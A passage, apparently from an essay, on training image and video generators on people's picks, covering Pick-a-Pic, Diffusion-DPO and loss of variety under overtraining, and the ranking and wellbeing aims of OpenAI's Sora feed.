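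People can pick an image at a glance, and they usually can't be wrong about whether they like it. To build the dataset Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) ran a website where people typed a description, saw two generated images and chose the better one. The first release contained more than 500,000 choices. PickScore, a model trained on these choices, predicted users' choices correctly 70.5% of the time, while human experts scored 68.0% on the same test.

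*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace et al., 2023) then used a larger version of the dataset to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Evaluators preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's about 70% of the time, which makes training on picks a success, at least when success is measured by further picks. The training data came from people choosing images for their own descriptions, and the evaluators were different people, so the improvement doesn't depend on flattering anyone.

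*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark et al., 2023) reports that generators trained too much directly on scores of this kind produced less varied images and could converge on a single high-scoring style. Scaling back the trained changes could restore variety. If users value variety, this matches the prediction that stronger training eventually widens the gap. Comparing two images can't measure how much users value variety, because someone may choose the glossier portrait every time and still tire of seeing only glossy portraits.

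In 2025, Krea, which makes image tools, released a model designed to avoid the "AI look" of waxy skin and blurred backgrounds, which it blamed on this kind of averaging. It argued that pooling many people's choices helps with anatomy or legible text, where there is a right answer, but hurts a model in matters of taste. Krea was promoting its own product, although its argument is consistent with Besbes and colleagues' account of niche tastes. Midjourney, a popular image generator, has tried a different remedy. It asks users to rank pairs of images, builds a personal style from their answers, and has applied that style by default since 2025. Neither company has published evidence on whether people still like their images better weeks later.

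### Feeds in which a model makes the videos

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a product that combined an AI video generator with a feed. Meta's Vibes was a feed of short AI-made videos that adapted to the viewer. OpenAI's Sora was an app in which people generated videos, often of themselves and their friends, and scrolled through other people's. OpenAI said that Sora's ranking used views, likes, comments, remixes, the user's own posts and, unless the user turned this off, their past ChatGPT conversations. It also said it would favour posts likely to inspire people to make something rather than scroll passively, let users steer the feed in their own words, and periodically ask them about their well-being.

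OpenAI used those signals to choose which finished videos to show. In its description of the ranking, the company did not say whether it also trained the video model on them. Users still supplied the ideas, so in practice Sora was closer to an ordinary feed whose videos took very little effort to make than to a generator trained on its audience's choices.

At Sora's launch, Altman said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that it had made their lives better than they would otherwise have been, and that OpenAI would close the service if it couldn't achieve this. The standard was unusually clear, with a deadline and a consequence, and it relied on users' reflective judgement, which most platforms avoid measuring. OpenAI is now winding Sora down, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) attributes the decision to competition from Anthropic, so it remains unclear whether users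 would have voted to keep it.
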